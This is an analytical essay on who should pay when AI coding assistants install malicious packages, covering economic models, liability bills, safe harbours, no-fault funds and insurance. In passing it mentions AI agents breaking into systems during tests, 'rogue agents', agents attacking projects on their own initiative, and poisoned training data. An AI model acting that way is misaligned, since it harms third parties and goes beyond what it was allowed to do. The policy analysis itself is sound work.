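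In Varian's model, each person weighs the cost of effort against what a working system is worth to them. When the chance of success depends on the total effort of two people, person 1 stops where v₁P′ = c₁. Here v₁ is the value of the system to person 1, P′ is the extra chance of success from a little more effort, and c₁ is the cost of that effort. But the effort also benefits person 2, so the best stopping point for both people together is where (v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁. Without intervention, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and the other free-rides, even if the other could do the work at lower cost.

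If person 1 can prevent failure at lower cost than person 2, fining person 1 an amount equal to v₂ when the system fails makes the private and social conditions identical. This formalizes Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider rule, but Varian, citing Shavell, warns that the rule is right only in special cases. When reliability depends on the weakest link, everyone has to make an effort, so strict liability for one party is not enough and the court must use a negligence rule instead.

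Software has examples of both. An attacker who wants to publish a false release needs only one badly protected credential, as at Cline, so everyone who holds one must be careful. Package checks are closer to total effort, because a good check by the vendor can make up for a hasty developer. Varian found that when people act one after another, reliability is no better, and may be worse, than when they act at the same time, because the first can leave the work to the next. A vendor leaves the work to its customers in this way when it relies on their review.

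Splitting the loss among the parties does not solve the problem. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) argues that dividing strict liability in proportion to each party's contribution encourages strategic behaviour, including free-riding. Suppose the vendor, developer and maintainer each had to pay a third of any loss. The vendor would still run its check, because that would reduce its share by about $33,000. The developer's review would then reduce the total loss by $50,000 but the developer's share by less than $17,000, so the developer would skip it. The maintainer would do the same, and the total cost would be $120,000 instead of $100,000.

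In theory, a negligence rule requiring both the vendor's check and the maintainer's review would work better, because each party would bear the full loss its own failure caused. The rule works only if the court chooses the right standard and both parties can pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes more broadly that no party able to reduce the harm should be free of liability. It criticizes current law for exposing the person who approves an agent's last step to more liability than the designer of the component that caused the error.

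### Would vendor liability make software safer?

August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, are more sceptical of making vendors pay. In their model, users decide whether to install security fixes, which takes time and testing, and users who don't install them increase the risk for everyone else. The model compares three policies: making the vendor compensate users for losses from zero-day attacks (attacks that begin before a fix exists), making the vendor pay part of the cost of installing fixes, and having the state set a minimum security standard.

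Making the vendor compensate users for losses mostly made society worse off. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a summary of this research, the vendor sometimes invested more in security, but it also set its price to limit the number of users it might have to compensate. Standards worked better where zero-day attacks were rare, and sharing the cost of fixes worked better where they were common.

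Shavell treats a higher price as an advantage, because customers then take account of the harm. The two analyses disagree partly because Shavell assumes that sellers compete, whereas August and Tunca assume a vendor that can use its price to restrict use. The leading coding assistants compete hard, but there are few of them, so the effect of a higher price probably falls between the two accounts.

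August and Tunca's results also have to be applied to malicious code with care. In their model, the vendor compensates its own customers, but the victims in the running example mostly have no relationship with the vendor. Paying people to install updates faster helps against accidental flaws, but it would also spread a malicious update faster. The argument for minimum standards applies best to malicious code.

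### Models of the AI supply chain

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how a company that trains a general AI model and a firm that builds on it respond to minimum safety rules, rather than to damages. The two first agree how to share revenue. The model provider then invests in safety, and the downstream firm adds to it. If a weak rule applies only to the downstream firm, the final product can become less safe than with no rule, because the provider knows the firm must reach the minimum anyway and cuts its own effort. Suitable rules for both can make the product safer and leave both companies better off.

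Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds competition among the downstream firms and does not find this backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, the provider chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms add their own safety work and compete for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents at first, but the provider still gains from investing in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

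The provider may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Its return grows with the number of firms it serves, and if it serves enough of them, it may invest so much that the firms invest nothing themselves.

An extension makes the provider liable as well. If the law only moves part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety does not change, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and everyone ends up with the same profit as before. New liability makes prevention more valuable, but it also lowers profits and so reduces the amount of business that benefits from safety work. Safety improves if most of the new liability is for accidents that investment can prevent.

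Tsoy excludes catastrophes and assumes that firms are similar, regulation is perfectly enforced and the AI model does not transform the market. The result about moving liability also requires the parties to bargain over both fees and safety work. A model provider and a tool vendor can do that. The forty companies and the consumers have no contract with either, so it matters a great deal to them whom the law lets them sue.

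Other writers disagree more directly about the provider's liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours making the AI developer alone strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects to relying on the provider for everything, because the provider cannot foresee risks that arise only once someone connects its model to particular tools and permissions.

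For malicious code in shared software, the objection is persuasive when the harm comes from the vendor's own choices, such as what permissions to give an agent, but much less so when it comes from poisoned training data. Making the vendor liable to third parties for a poisoned model would encourage it to demand better testing from the model's provider. But the vendor could pass the cost of a failure on to the provider only if their contract allowed it to recover more than a year's fees.

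## Proposals for strict liability, safe harbours and insurance

Lawmakers, campaigners and companies have proposed many changes to who pays when AI causes harm, and the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 brought new support for several of them. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that strict liability in particular was gaining ground. Most drafters had disasters or the largest developers in mind. The running example involves a $10 million loss, no injuries and a tool vendor that may not have trained its own model, so whether a bill would help the victims often depends on its definitions and thresholds.

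### Strict liability for catastrophes

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It would declare the training and release of the most powerful models an abnormally dangerous (or "ultrahazardous") activity, the legal category that includes blasting, and so make their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. No state appears to have adopted the bill, which has no force until a legislature does.

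The institute's two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that the bill is needed because victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few laboratories, and because the laboratories use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. The bill would therefore void any clause that makes another company indemnify a developer for liability under the act. OpenAI could no longer rely on its customers' indemnity for such claims.

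A single attack like the one in the running example would fall far short of the $1 billion threshold. Even if a court counted wiped servers and lost files as property damage, it would take more than a hundred such attacks in a year to pass it. The clause on critical infrastructure has no dollar minimum, so a package that shut down a regional power grid could qualify with a much smaller loss, but an attack on forty ordinary companies would not. The bill also exempts everyone except the model's developers, so a vendor that builds its assistant on another company's model would owe nothing under it, though the victims could still bring their existing claims.

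The bill covers developers that have carried out at least one training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, although the summary applies that threshold to individual models. A large laboratory would therefore remain covered even if it trained its coding model with less computing power, but a smaller laboratory with an equally dangerous model could fall outside the bill. An article in Lawfare warns that fixed size thresholds can quickly miss dangerous models as new designs achieve more at smaller scales. It also proposes that if one leading AI company causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should cover the rest. This would not affect the running example, because any of those companies could pay $10 million.

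Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts or state legislatures should extend the old category of ultrahazardous activities to AI. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro reasons that some danger therefore remains however careful everyone is, as with dynamite. Strict liability would also spare juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

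Porcaro concedes that the category has traditionally depended on a risk of physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. Courts also usually reserve it for uncommon activities, and ordinary coding help is common. The danger can be controlled too, since checking a package's age and history would remove much of it in the running example. The category fits OpenAI's tests better, because few organisations switch off a powerful model's safeguards and ask it to attack networks.

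Porcaro's version could also put liability on the wrong person, because it might make the company hosting the model and the model's user jointly and severally liable. In the running example, the user, a developer with a $20 subscription, could then owe the whole loss without having been careless.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A model provider that had to pay for whatever its customers did might prefer to sell the finished product itself and control how people use it. The Future of Life Institute's bill illustrates the worry about open-source AI. It would make a developer that lets others download its model liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, including one caused by somebody else's altered version.

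Some scholars prefer to keep the existing negligence standard. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for AI models, because it is general and flexible enough for a new field. That flexibility is useful against a new kind of attack, but a company still cannot recover losses that negligence law does not cover.

### Bills that could reach smaller losses

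Rhode Island legislators have tried twice to let people sue AI developers for individual injuries. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) was still in committee in April. The bill would make whoever trained or fine-tuned an AI system liable if the system's conduct would count as negligence or an intentional wrong, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). Gilrein (2026), testifying for the industry group TechNet, called this unprecedented and argued that strict liability should apply to inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology.

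The bill is less harsh than the objection suggests. The developer would be liable regardless of its own care, but only if the system did something wrongful. That resembles an employer's liability for an employee, and it would fill the gap left because an AI system can't legally commit a wrong.

Under the previous year's version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), a model's developer could escape liability by proving that the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. An assistant that installed a three-day-old package without looking it up would probably fail that test. But the bill also excused "a capabilities failure", which roughly means that the model is not good enough at its task, and a bad choice of package may qualify. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly's description, developers of AI systems would also not be liable for harm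 caused by a negligent user, so the model provider would blame the programmer who submitted the change after a glance. The bill suits cases where an agent attacks a project on its own initiative much better than cases where it picks a bad package.

The other model bill from the same nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), sets no minimum loss. It would make a frontier model a product under state law and extend product liability to its outputs, which would largely settle whether harmful code is a defect or mere information. Model developers would have to keep logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. This would help a consumer who had to prove which assistant wrote the code. An approval step that people can't realistically use would not be enough to excuse a bad design.

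The bill also covers people its drafters probably did not mean to burden. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a frontier model, even for their own purposes. If the model is defective, every deployer whose acts were a proximate cause of the harm is jointly and severally liable. That could include the developer in the running example. The downstream company, and perhaps GitHub, might count as a "distributor", which includes a business that makes a model's output available to others. GitHub could still rely on section 230, because federal law overrides state law. The volunteer maintainer would probably not be liable, having neither used the model nor acted in the course of business.

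The forty companies could still lose under this bill because it leaves "harm" undefined and relies on each state's product liability law, which usually doesn't compensate pure economic loss.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, could help the companies more. It would create a federal product liability claim against developers of AI systems for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so on its face it could remove the companies' main obstacle. The vendor would very probably count as a developer of the assistant, even if it had licensed the model. The bill does not appear to have reached a vote, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

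*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests a more modest change. If a victim showed that an agent had departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, a court would presume the developer liable unless the developer proved otherwise. In the running example, the consumers would need to show only that checking new packages was good practice and that the agent had not done so. The vendor would then have to prove that it had met the applicable standards.

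Haykel also points out that new claims alone would not change the rule in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia that a claimant who is even one percent at fault can recover nothing. A vendor there might argue that a consumer without a back-up was partly to blame. Most other states reduce the award and bar it only when the claimant's share of the fault reaches about half.

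Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes that a developer pay extra damages when a small accident reveals that it was risking a catastrophe too large to insure, because nobody could collect damages for the catastrophe itself. Suppose every attack like the running example came with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the same failure would cause a $20 billion disaster. The extra damages would be $20 million. But the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensatory damages. If only the consumers could claim, $20 million would be twenty times their $1 million loss.

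### Making the final seller of software liable

In March 2020 the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to plan the country's cyber defence, recommended making "final goods assemblers" liable for attacks that exploit known flaws they have left unfixed. The assembler is the business that licenses the finished product to its user. In the running example that is the downstream company, which would be liable only after somebody had identified the malicious package. Consumers who lost their files before then, on the first day, would get nothing, and a company that downloaded the library directly from volunteers would have no final seller to sue.

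The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed legislation to stop software companies with market power from disclaiming all liability, and a safe harbour based partly on the federal Secure Software Development Framework. Congress passed no such law, but under the safe harbour, a downstream company that had followed the framework and still missed the malicious package might have owed its customers nothing.

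The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 favours lighter regulation and has no comparable plan. In October, however, Kahn reports that the White House ordered the leading AI companies to disclose any incidents involving rogue agents immediately and to help the affected organisations repair the damage. The order could help a victim whose systems an agent had broken into, but it probably would not cover an agent that installed a criminal's package while doing its assigned work. Help with repairs also would not compensate victims for lost income.

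### The European dispute

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made the causal link easier to prove. Once a claimant had shown a relevant breach of duty, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output.

Unlike the product liability directive, this one would have let companies claim, but its benefits for the forty companies would have been limited. Its disclosure rules applied only to AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, which ordinary coding assistants are not. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The losses that counted would still have depended on national law, so a German court could have accepted the causal link but rejected the claim for financial loss.

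In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules, aiming to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. On 22 October 2026 the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over reviving the proposal. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes and asked for a law that also covers testing and development.

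Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also maintained that the act is sufficient. But the act works through supervision and fines, which do not compensate victims. Axel Voss, also from the centre-right, has criticised the act's enforcement and joined those who see gaps in the law.

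The case for extending liability to tests is strong, because product liability begins only when a company puts a product on the market, and OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. The consumers in the running example do not need that change, because the vendor had already released its assistant. The forty companies would benefit if a new act entitled businesses to compensation for financial loss, but that is a different and more expensive reform. A speech in Parliament does not revive the directive, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

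### Limits on liability and safe harbours

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from the largest claims. According to Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026), it would have shielded a frontier developer from liability if its AI killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer would need a public safety plan and must not have acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill applies to models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

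OpenAI defended SB 3444, saying it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261. That bill would require safety plans and incident reports, and would make developers liable for certain harm to children. Neither bill would change the outcome of the running example. Legal experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

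Illinois's SB 3444 would begin shielding AI developers from liability at almost the same level of loss at which the Future of Life Institute's bill would begin holding them strictly liable. If a supply-chain attack cost as much as NotPetya and a court treated the damaged data as property, a merely negligent developer would owe nothing under the Illinois bill but could be liable for the whole loss under the institute's. The Illinois rule is hard to justify because it removes a negligent developer's liability only once the harm is very large.

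OpenAI's public position has since moved. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and for prompt written notice to organisations whose systems a model breaks into during testing. It did not propose paying those organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has gone further by suggesting a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc, who relays a Politico report. The framework's effect on the running example would depend on whether it covered everything such a model does or only attacks by the model itself, because installing a criminal's package is not obviously an attack by the model.

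Haykel describes the 2025 version of California's SB 813, which would have created a safe harbour by letting the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September 2026, after it had passed the legislature. In describing the version that passed, Lehane mentions only a way to designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, not a legal defence.

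A certificate with the earlier defence might have defeated the consumers' claims over their lost files, even if the certifier had never tested how the assistant chose packages. Haykel's main objection is that certifiers need customers and may compete by being lenient. AI also changes so quickly that a strict audit can be out of date within weeks, and the attorney general may not know enough to notice. A narrower safe harbour could avoid some of these problems by protecting a vendor only against claims that its package check had missed something, and only if the check met a current, published test.

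Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (2025) would give AI developers immunity for errors their systems make when used by licensed professionals. A developer would have to publish detailed documentation, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently. Doctors and lawyers would be responsible for advice they had prepared with AI. Most programmers have no licence, so the act would not cover the running example.

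In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants lawmakers to focus on harmful uses of AI instead of its development. The firm has a financial interest because it invests in AI start-ups, but its concern that large penalties could deter small companies is reasonable. In the running example, though, the person who misused the AI has disappeared, so a rule that held only that person liable would leave the victims with the loss.

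### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Haykel calls this the "net" and values it mainly for its speed. The United States already has such a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a 75-cent tax on each dose for every disease the vaccine protects against.

A fund for AI-assisted code could cost each subscriber little. If ten million subscribers to coding assistants each paid ten cents a month, the fund would collect $12 million a year, enough to cover one attack like the running example. The forty companies could recover their financial losses, and the consumers would not have to sue over $500 each.

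Victims might still need to prove that an assistant had introduced the code, which is difficult when many agents leave no trace. A fund covering all malicious packages would avoid that problem, but users of assistants would then pay for attacks that didn't involve assistants. A flat charge would also treat careful and careless vendors the same. The fund would therefore need to charge riskier vendors more, or recover money from those whose assistants lacked basic checks. Either approach would bring back some of the argument over fault. No legislature appears close to creating such a fund.

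### What insurers cover

The forty companies' most likely source of payment today is their own cyber insurance. A typical policy pays to restore data and, usually after a waiting period of several hours, replaces income lost because of an attack. It also covers many third-party claims over a security failure. Since 2023, policies at Lloyd's of London have had to exclude at least the most destructive state-backed attacks, so an insurer might refuse to pay if investigators traced the package to a government.

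General liability insurance is much less useful here. It covers injury and damage to tangible property, and electronic data has not counted as tangible property under the standard American form since 2001. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. These exclusions may matter greatly to a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they make little difference to a claim over deleted files, which these policies mostly did not cover before.

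Exclusions in professional liability insurance could have more effect, because software companies buy this cover against claims that their products caused a financial loss. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. A downstream company with that clause could be uninsured because one programmer had used an assistant. Munich Re, by contrast, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and some insurers at Lloyd's began covering losses from AI errors in 2025.

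Compulsory insurance would help when a vendor is too poor to pay. Insurers could also charge less to vendors that check packages, much as they do for buildings with sprinklers. The European Parliament asked for compulsory cover for high-risk AI in 2020, but the Commission's 2022 proposal left the question to a later review. Nuclear power offers a more developed precedent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a reactor accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect prompt payment up to the cap, but the cap does not reduce the damage an accident could cause.

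Software is harder to insure than separate buildings because one malicious package can hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. Several vendors may also use the same AI model and repeat the same mistake. Insurers respond with low coverage limits and exclusions. For this reason, the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy considered federal support for catastrophic cyber losses.

Compulsory liability insurance would also not pay victims who have no legal claim. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance will probably not make companies bear the cost of their risks unless the law also makes them liable. In the running example, if the economic loss rule blocks the forty companies' claim, the vendor's package check reduces its expected liability by only half of what the check costs. An insurer could not afford to discount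 the premium by more than that reduction, so the vendor would buy the policy and skip the check.

The forty companies' own insurance pays whether or not anyone else is liable. Their insurers then normally take over the companies' right to sue the vendor, but face the same difficulty recovering a purely financial loss.
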